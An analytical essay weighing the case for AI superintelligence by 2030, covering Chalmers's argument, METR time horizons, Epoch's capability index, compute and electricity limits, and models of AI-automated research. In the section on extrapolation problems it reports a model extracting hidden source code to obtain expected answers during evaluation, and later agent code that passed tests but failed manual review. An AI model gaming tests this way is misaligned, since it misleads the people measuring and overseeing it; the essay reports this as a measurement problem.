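- AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

AI++ is a much higher standard than most definitions of superintelligence. A system could greatly outperform the best humans without being that far ahead of them. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Before long, AI will exist.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
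3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every step. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban on research and a loss of interest. Chalmers does not count a lack of ability as a defeater, so the argument fails if people turn out not to be clever enough to build AI+. If anything that prevents AI++ counted as a defeater, the conclusion would amount to little more than the claim that AI++ will come unless something stops it.

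He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on whether people build the first AI with a method they can improve. Raising children creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve that method to get much cleverer children. Developers can usually improve a learning program.

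The third premise, which is Good's, is that each system designs a slightly better one, which does the same. Chalmers says its crucial assumption is the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th improvement takes intelligence past 100 times its original level. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

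Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he suspects that small gains in intelligence can lead to large breakthroughs. He also considers whether the ability that improves itself might be too narrow. AI could keep improving at programming, for example, without becoming equally good at science, diplomacy or war. He calls this a correlation obstacle and leaves it open.

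He thinks that if anything prevents an intelligence explosion, it will most likely be that people or AI systems don't want one. That looks more realistic now than it did in 2010. A bill to ban superintelligence is before Congress, and OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. A temporary pause at one company only delays an intelligence explosion, but a lasting international ban would fully qualify as a defeater.

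The argument gives only a loose timeline, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, although he thought it more likely than not by 2100. One can therefore accept every step and still think superintelligence by 2030 is very unlikely.

### The argument for superintelligence by 2030

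The current argument starts from existing systems and has a deadline:

1. Measured AI capability keeps rising at about its recent rate.
2. AI takes over much of AI research, and this speeds up progress.
3. By the end of 2030, the resulting AI outperforms the best humans by a wide margin at virtually all cognitive work, not only at tasks whose results are easy to check.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, defends a version of the last two premises. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it automates AI research. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything.

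The first premise extends a trend, such as the growing length of the software tasks that AI can complete. The second is Good's feedback loop, except that it can begin before AI is better than people at everything, a possibility that Chalmers also noted. The third is that Chalmers's correlation obstacle does not arise. The new argument also omits "absent defeaters", so anyone who assigns probabilities to these premises has to allow for wars, chip shortages and bans.

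Suppose someone gives the first premise a probability of 0.8. She gives the second 0.6, assuming the first is true, and the third 0.5, assuming the first two are true. The probability that all three are true is then:

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24

These numbers are invented, but they show how someone can consider every premise at least as likely as not and still think the whole argument will probably fail.

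The product is easy to misuse. In this example, each number after the first already assumes that the earlier premises are true. If she had judged each premise separately, she could multiply the numbers only if the premises were independent, and they clearly aren't. AI that speeds up research would help keep capability rising, while a shortage of chips would hurt both. With separate probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the chance that all three premises are true could be as high as 0.5, if the third is true only when the others are. It could also be zero, because the chances of failure (0.2, 0.4 and 0.5) add up to more than 1, so at least one premise could fail in every possible case.

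Even if 0.24 is correct, it is only the probability that superintelligence arrives by 2030 in this particular way. Human researchers could still discover a much better design, for example, even if AI doesn't take over much of AI research. If there were a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2030 whenever at least one premise failed, the total probability would be 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.1, or about 0.32.

The result also depends on how many steps she divides the argument into. If she split the second premise into two steps and gave each a cautious 0.7, the premise's probability would fall from 0.6 to 0.49 and her final answer from 0.24 to about 0.20, without any new evidence.

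People with very different opinions can arrive at similar probabilities. Someone who gives the three premises 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.243, almost the same as before, but has few doubts about AI research and serious doubts about whether the gains will spread to other work. New evidence about that spread should change their mind much more than evidence about research speed. The premises are therefore more useful for finding out where people disagree than for producing a number.

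### Direction, speed and scale

Williams separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. According to him, many people in AI safety expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, become superintelligent soon afterwards and then transform the world very quickly. Each expectation is about the speed and scale of progress as well as its direction.

He is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, among whom he counts Steven Pinker and Narayanan. But he thinks their best arguments show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the effects on society more gradual. They don't show that AI is heading toward something other than superintelligence. He knows of no decisive sceptical argument, so he thinks sceptics should accept that the other side may be right and that collective decisions should reflect this.

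This helps correct debates in which one side describes the trend, the other disputes the date, and each mistakenly thinks it has refuted the other. It also explains how a person can expect AI to do more and more of its own research and still reject the claim about 2030.

A prediction can be right about the direction of AI progress and still be wrong about superintelligence. In the example with shrinking gains, every generation is more intelligent than the last, but the total gain never exceeds 21%. An AI that keeps improving could level off below superintelligence, or stay so uneven that it never outperforms people at virtually all cognitive work. Whether superintelligence arrives at all therefore depends on the scale of the improvement.

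### Who benefits from the claim

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that talk of superintelligence serves the people who build AI. In his account, they warn of a catastrophe, present themselves as the only ones responsible enough to prevent it, and use that role to attract enormous investment and avoid democratic control. Meanwhile, he says, the public pays less attention to existing harms, such as software that tracks warehouse workers' every movement. He adds that predicting superintelligence can help bring it about, because money and researchers move to the companies that predict it.

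*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025), a review of research on existential risks from AI, argues that speculation about the worst outcomes gets in the way of regulating present harms.

O'Sullivan is persuasive about incentives, but a company's financial motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. The idea of superintelligence is much older than the companies now selling AI. The philosopher David Thorstad lists academic defenders of an intelligence explosion from Good in the 1960s to Chalmers and Bostrom, and Williams points out that people outside the industry with good forecasting records take it seriously too. O'Sullivan doesn't really claim otherwise, and he writes that his proposals, such as giving workers a say in the software that manages them, don't depend on whether superintelligence arrives.

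Motives do matter when the only evidence is somebody's word. If a company's chief executive says that unreleased models are astonishing, outsiders should discount the statement until they can test the models. But past failed predictions are a better reason to doubt the forecasts than anybody's financial interests. O'Sullivan points out that researchers have promised human-level AI in "a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021, though he later disowned the estimate.

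In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made the kind of claim that worries O'Sullivan. According to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, Wang cited a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which a mathematician at Anthropic had announced after working with the company's Claude model. Wang concluded that AI now has the intelligence to greatly surpass people in every field and lacks only know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Meta gains if investors believe him. Mathematicians can check the proof without trusting either company, and Williams reports that it has passed independent verification. But the proof doesn't establish Wang's conclusion about every other field, which is much harder to check.

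## How fast measured capability is rising, and whether the trend can continue

The argument for superintelligence by 2030 starts from the premise that measured AI capability will keep rising at about its recent rate. People who defend this premise usually cite the time horizon, a measure that the nonprofit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

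Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no test was both easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025. METR wanted a scale that would last, so it combined several sets of tasks and compared their difficulty by how long they take humans to complete.

### From human hours to a time horizon

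The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a person anywhere from about a second to more than eight hours. METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to attempt most of them. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. If one person needed an hour and another needed four, the geometric mean would be √(1 × 4), or two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

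METR then connects the model to a scaffold and has it attempt each task six times. Programs grade the results, and reviewers look for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One can write such a curve as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs, p(t) is the predicted chance that the model succeeds, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Only the ratio t / h matters, so lengthening a task from one minute to two has the same effect as lengthening it from one hour to two.

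A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, not to how long a model can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also excludes work that someone could easily split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as one-hour tasks, but fixing a complicated program can be a long task if each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

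### The trend since GPT-4

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | Released April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
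| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | No reliable upper limit |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which published them in January with a larger set of tasks. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent values by up to about a fifth, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable.

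The doubling time depends heavily on the starting year. In the January figures, it is about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Horizons would grow 3.6-fold per year at the slowest of these rates and 17-fold at the fastest. Most later estimates are around four months, or eightfold growth per year. In May 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizons.

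Some of the apparent acceleration came from changing the test. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. METR thinks the new set of tasks is better, but switching to it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper.

The slowest rate is nevertheless hard to reconcile with results from 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra calculates that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in March.

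It is harder to say how much faster progress has become. Claude Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. But in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) points to the enormous confidence interval and quotes METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy". Four months seems a reasonable central estimate, but the true figure could be much lower or higher.

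METR has since relied less on the original tasks. In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgement.

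### Reliability at 50% and 80%

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, so METR also publishes 80% horizons. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of the gap in 2025. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, its chance of success halves with each additional 50% horizon:

p(t) = 2^(−t / h)

This is the pⁿ formula for compounding errors, with minutes instead of steps. By this formula, the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

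GPT-5 doesn't fit Ord's model. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported when the results came out that GPT-5's 50% horizon on METR's original tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The two measured horizons put b in METR's curve at about 0.8, so the curve can be compared with Ord's model at other task lengths.

| Human time for the task | GPT-5's success on a logistic curve | GPT-5's success at a constant failure rate |
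|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 93% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |
| 16 hours | 17% | 0.8% |

GPT-5 did worse on short tasks than Ord's model predicts, and the fitted curve gives it much better chances on long tasks than his model does. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

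This also limits the value of trying again. If every such task were a coin toss, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. If a third of the tasks were certain successes, a third impossible and a third coin tosses, the figure would be 62.5%.

The choice of statistical model matters even more at very high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only about 3 minutes on a logistic curve as flat as GPT-5's. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. It has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so requiring 80% reliability mainly delays each milestone.

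### Extrapolating to a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours, so going from a 16-hour horizon to a month-long one takes about 3.4 doublings. At 89 days per doubling, a model would get there in 10 months, in January 2027. At four months per doubling it would take 14 months, until May 2027, and at 196 days it would take 22 months, until January 2028.

The same method gives dates for 80% reliability and for a working year of 2,000 hours. The 80% calculation starts from the four hours that Naam cites for Claude Mythos Preview in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

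| Target, counting from March 2026 | Doublings | 89 days each | Four months each | 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work at 50% | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| One month of work at 80% | 5.4 | 16 months | 22 months | 35 months |
| One year of work at 50% | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 45 months |

Even at the slowest rate, models would reach a one-year horizon in December 2029. The disagreement about doubling times therefore matters a lot for the next two years, but much less for whether models reach long horizons by the end of 2030. Whether the trend continues at all and what a one-year horizon would mean are more important questions.

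### Problems with the extrapolation

Claude Mythos Preview is already at the edge of what METR's test could measure. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used then. It needs tasks that a model fails to place that model on the scale, and only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

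Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating. That is a difference of almost 25 times, or 4.6 doublings, so a trend line through this model's result isn't very reliable.

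The human times may also be too long. METR's testers have little background on each task, much like new employees, and METR says an expert who knew the project would probably need less time. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of testers is very small and biased. These are good criticisms of the horizons, but not necessarily of the doubling time. If every human time were four times too long, a 16-hour horizon would really be four hours. The trend line would be lower but equally steep, and each milestone would come two doublings later, which is eight months at a four-month doubling time. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error changed with task length, which is possible because background knowledge may save more time on a long project than on a short one.

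Naam argues that the level is wrong by much more than a factor of four. Using company data on real research work, he calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Real tasks are messier than METR's. Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the trend.

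However, other figures from the same company give more support to the trend. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents thus did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, which suggests that the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. Some of this gain may reflect changes in which tasks employees gave them. The quick gains at lower success rates are compatible with the low 80% horizon, since agents may be getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming dependable on easy ones.

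Exponential growth can also turn into an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. METR says it has no evidence of a slowdown, but the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. If horizons were following a standard S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, growth at 16 hours would be only 1.6% slower than without a ceiling, and METR's data are far too noisy to detect that. The past trend is decent evidence about the next few doublings but weak evidence about the seventh.

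Finally, nobody has agreed on a time horizon that would amount to superintelligence. A model with a one-year horizon would succeed half the time at technical projects that take a skilled person a year. That would be extraordinary, but skilled people can already do those projects. The measure can't include tasks that even the best humans could never finish, and it doesn't cover negotiation, medicine or writing novels.

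### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the trend differently. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it, and the predicted score rises along another logistic curve as capability increases relative to difficulty.

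This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. If an old model and a later one both took one benchmark, and the later model and a new one both took a harder benchmark, the later model's scores on both can be used to compare the old and new models.

Epoch found that the best score rose roughly 15 points per year after April 2024, about 90% faster than the earlier rate of about 8. Its later estimate is 14 points per year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points per year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The last two figures cover different periods and possibly different models, so the gap between them isn't good evidence of further acceleration. Progress at Anthropic may have become faster still, but METR's *Independent Assessment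 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied most on evidence that the company largely redacted.

Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and four ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, so the best score rose 16 points in 13 months. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places. But when Hong (2026) gave them real tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, neither met the standard for an Epoch employee.

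A steady rise in the ECI is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. At 14 to 16.4 points per year, it would double every 3.7 to 4.3 months. This agrees well with the four-month estimate but is only partly independent of it, because the rule was fitted to METR's results and both measures depend heavily on automatically graded tests.

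Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies have focused their efforts and software can easily check the answers. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no outside tools, but it had too little earlier data to be sure. The premise that measured capability keeps rising is therefore best supported for tasks with easily checked answers.

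### FrontierMath and saturated benchmarks

FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and says the model "saturates" the test. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, the model then solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

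The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The number of Tier 4 problems fell from 50 to 43. The corrections can't explain much of the gain. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible and the 2025 model had failed them all, its score on the rest would have been only about 9%.

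A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. The logistic curve behind the ECI shows why this happens. Suppose a benchmark has 43 problems, a difficulty of 140 and an illustrative steepness.

| Model's capability | Expected score | Problems solved out of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2% | 0.8 |
| 130 | 12% | 5.1 |
| 140 | 50% | 21.5 |
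| 150 | 88% | 37.9 |
| 160 | 98% | 42.2 |
| 170 | 99.8% | 42.9 |

When the model improves from 140 to 150, it solves about 16 more problems. An equal improvement from 160 to 170 adds less than one problem, which could easily be luck. The bottom of the scale has the same weakness, so the 5% in 2025 wasn't a precise measurement either.

Saturation can make progress appear to have stopped when the test is just too easy to measure further gains. It can also make a model look more broadly capable than it is. According to Second Thoughts, language models were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks. GPT-6 Astra's score is far stronger evidence of mathematical ability than the 2018 result was of reading ability, but it doesn't show how much harder the problems could get before the model fails.

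Researchers can keep writing harder tests, and Epoch now has a benchmark of open problems in mathematics. But as models improve, fewer people can write suitable tasks, and timing humans on them becomes slow and expensive. To time one person on a month-long task, METR would have to pay for a month of skilled work, and it would need several people and many such tasks to get a reliable average. The measurements could therefore become worse when the predictions are most important.

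### Money, chips, memory and electricity

The trend has also depended on developers using much more computing power each year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of this pays for data centres. If spending kept growing at 77% a year, it would reach about $7.1 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of what the US economy now produces in a year. Spending will almost certainly grow more slowly, unless AI first makes the economy much larger.

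Chip supply has grown quickly so far. Fortune reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. Revenue also depends on prices, so the number of chips may have grown less. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it running. Three companies make nearly all of this memory, and a new memory factory takes years to build.

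Electricity is harder still to add quickly. Colossus 2 tops Epoch's list of the largest AI data centres operating in September 2026, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the largest site doubled in size every year, it would need about 15 gigawatts by September 2030. Developers can reduce the strain on each local grid by spreading a training run over several sites, but those sites need very fast connections to each other.

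Epoch examined these limits in a 2024 study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Power and chip production were the tightest constraints, ahead of training data and delays in moving information between chips. Aguirre's upper estimate for the large models of early 2025 was 10²⁶ operations. If that grew fourfold each year, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ in the middle of 2030, so rapid growth could continue for several more years within Epoch's limit. The study covers only what companies could build, and they will build it only if they expect to earn the money back.

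One reason to expect a slowdown is that developers can't keep increasing the share of computing they spend on reinforcement learning forever. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, argues that rapid increases in that share have made horizons grow unusually fast. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing and spends one on reinforcement learning. A year later it has 400 units and spends half of them this way, so reinforcement learning has grown 200-fold. If total computing then quadruples again and the share stays at one half, reinforcement learning grows only fourfold. The post therefore predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, although it still treats the current rate as a sign that AGI could be about three years away.

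Ord is more pessimistic about the returns. In 2025 he estimated from OpenAI's published charts that developers need about 100 times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement from 10 times as much computing per answer. Users have to pay for the extra computing per answer every time they run the model. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

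Running agents is becoming expensive. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of computing per day in October 2026, up 62% in a month, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, but the agents occupy chips that could otherwise train new models. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a shortage of chips slows progress less than it otherwise would.

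If each tenfold increase in computing adds a fixed number of doublings to the time horizon, and computing doubles each year instead of quadrupling, horizons would double every eight months instead of every four. As a rough estimate, starting from 16 hours in March 2026, they would reach one month around June 2028 and one year around November 2030. That slowdown would be severe for an industry that has planned for much faster growth. One-year horizons would arrive after 2030 only if progress slowed by more than half, or if the trend on METR's tasks broke for some other reason.

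## Whether AI can speed up its own development

I. J. Good argued for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided they can keep it under control.

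Good didn't say how much better each machine would be than the last or how long each one would take to build, and both affect whether the improvements turn into an explosion or fade out. The argument for superintelligence by 2030 requires a weaker starting assumption than Good's, since its second premise is only that AI takes over much of AI research and speeds up progress.

### A growth model

Economists describe research with a short equation, which people who study the intelligence explosion have adapted to AI software:

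growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of the software, meaning how much AI work a developer gets out of a fixed amount of computing. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much.
- E is research effort.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. Most people assume a lower value, because researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's work.
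- β (beta) measures how quickly progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out.
- c is a constant.

If a fixed group of people does the research, E stays the same and growth slows as A rises. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time A doubles, those chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in step with A. Putting A in place of E gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

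Growth accelerates only if λ/β exceeds 1, which means the help from the additional AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the work. If the ratio is below 1, the software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The table assumes that λ is 0.5 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling of A | Months if λ/β is 2 | Months if λ/β is 1 | Months if λ/β is 0.5 |
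|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10.1 | 12 | 17 |
| Third | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Fourth | 7.1 | 12 | 34 |
| Fifth | 6 | 12 | 48 |

With a ratio of 2, the model predicts infinitely many doublings within about six years and three months. That can't happen, because there must be some limit to how much work a given chip can do. The ratio therefore has to fall below 1 eventually, and we can't use the model to work out how far the software would have improved by then.

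Published estimates of the ratio fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's researchers estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish in 2024. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with 1.2 in the middle. They estimated a chance of about 60% that fully automated AI research would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and a chance of about 20% that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

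The range is hard to narrow with historical data because the number of AI researchers and the computing power they use have grown together. If both rise tenfold while the software improves, the data don't show how much of the improvement came from having more researchers.

### The work that AI doesn't speed up

The model assumes that AI does all the research. As long as people still do some of it, their part limits the overall gain. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the point about parallel processors in 1967:

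overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI makes eight of those weeks' work ten times faster. That work now takes 0.8 weeks and the rest still takes two, so the project takes 2.8 weeks and is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take two weeks, so the speedup could not exceed five times.

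| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speedup if AI is 10 times faster | If AI is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If AI covers 80% of the work, extending it to 95% helps more than making it ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this difference into a growth model. In this model, better technology produces more AI research per unit of computing and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks complement one another, so a surplus of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. A company that only runs more copies of the same AI will therefore eventually be limited by its human staff.

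Humans still make important judgements in AI development. In a July 2026 test, for example, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

Amdahl's law is a strong reason to doubt that partial automation could cause an explosion, but only a weak reason to doubt that it could cause a large speedup, such as five years of progress in one. The law also assumes that the mix of work stays the same. If programming takes almost no time, researchers can choose projects that need a lot of it, and the useful gain may be larger than the formula implies.

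### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training trial models, which takes chips and time no matter how clever the researchers are. If AI gave a company a hundred times as much research labour but the company had no more chips, the added researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use the existing ones.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily labour can replace computing. When σ is zero, every experiment needs fixed amounts of labour and computing. The higher σ is, the more a company can do with extra labour alone. The next table shows the effect of multiplying labour by 100 while leaving computing unchanged, using a standard economic formula that gives both inputs equal weight.

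| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on AI companies to estimate how easily labour can substitute for computing in AI research. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so more AI labour could keep speeding up research. Their alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. It gives an elasticity of substitution of about zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips.

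An example shows why the models disagree. If a company has 1,000 units of computing and a full-scale experiment takes 100, it can run ten. If it later has 10,000 units but a full-scale experiment takes 1,000, it can still run only ten. Its computing has become more plentiful only if researchers can learn the same things from smaller experiments.

Davidson argued in 2025 that AI systems doing research could often work around limited computing power. They could run smaller experiments, choose more informative ones, stop unpromising ones early and find ways to train each trial model with less computing. Better software would also reduce the computing each experiment needs. His argument is plausible for discoveries that carry over from small models to large ones, but some effects only appear at full scale, and extra research labour doesn't help much with those. Whitfill and Wu say that limited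 data on research computing and wages restrict their analysis, and they propose randomised trials to settle the question.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an elasticity of 1, which lies between these extremes. It gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending in US figures. If all other inputs stay fixed, doubling AI labour then multiplies research effort by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. For growth to accelerate, λ/β would have to exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so a ratio of 1.2 would no longer be enough, although it passes the original test.

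A weight of 0.7 on labour is probably too high for AI companies, which spend far more on computing relative to salaries than a typical laboratory does. But AI could also take over some work that now counts as a non-labour expense. The calculations also assume a fixed number of chips, while the actual supply is still growing.

### Why people misjudge the help they get

One way to find out whether AI speeds up research is to ask the researchers. METR tested how reliable such answers are in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 real tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools.

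According to the summary reprinted on 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and outside experts predicted a cut of 38% to 39%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards the developers still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

One possible reason is that waiting for an answer feels easier than working, even if checking and fixing the answer takes more time than it saved. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) adds that when an AI agent attempted a small set of the same tasks alone, its code often passed all the tests but very rarely a manual review.

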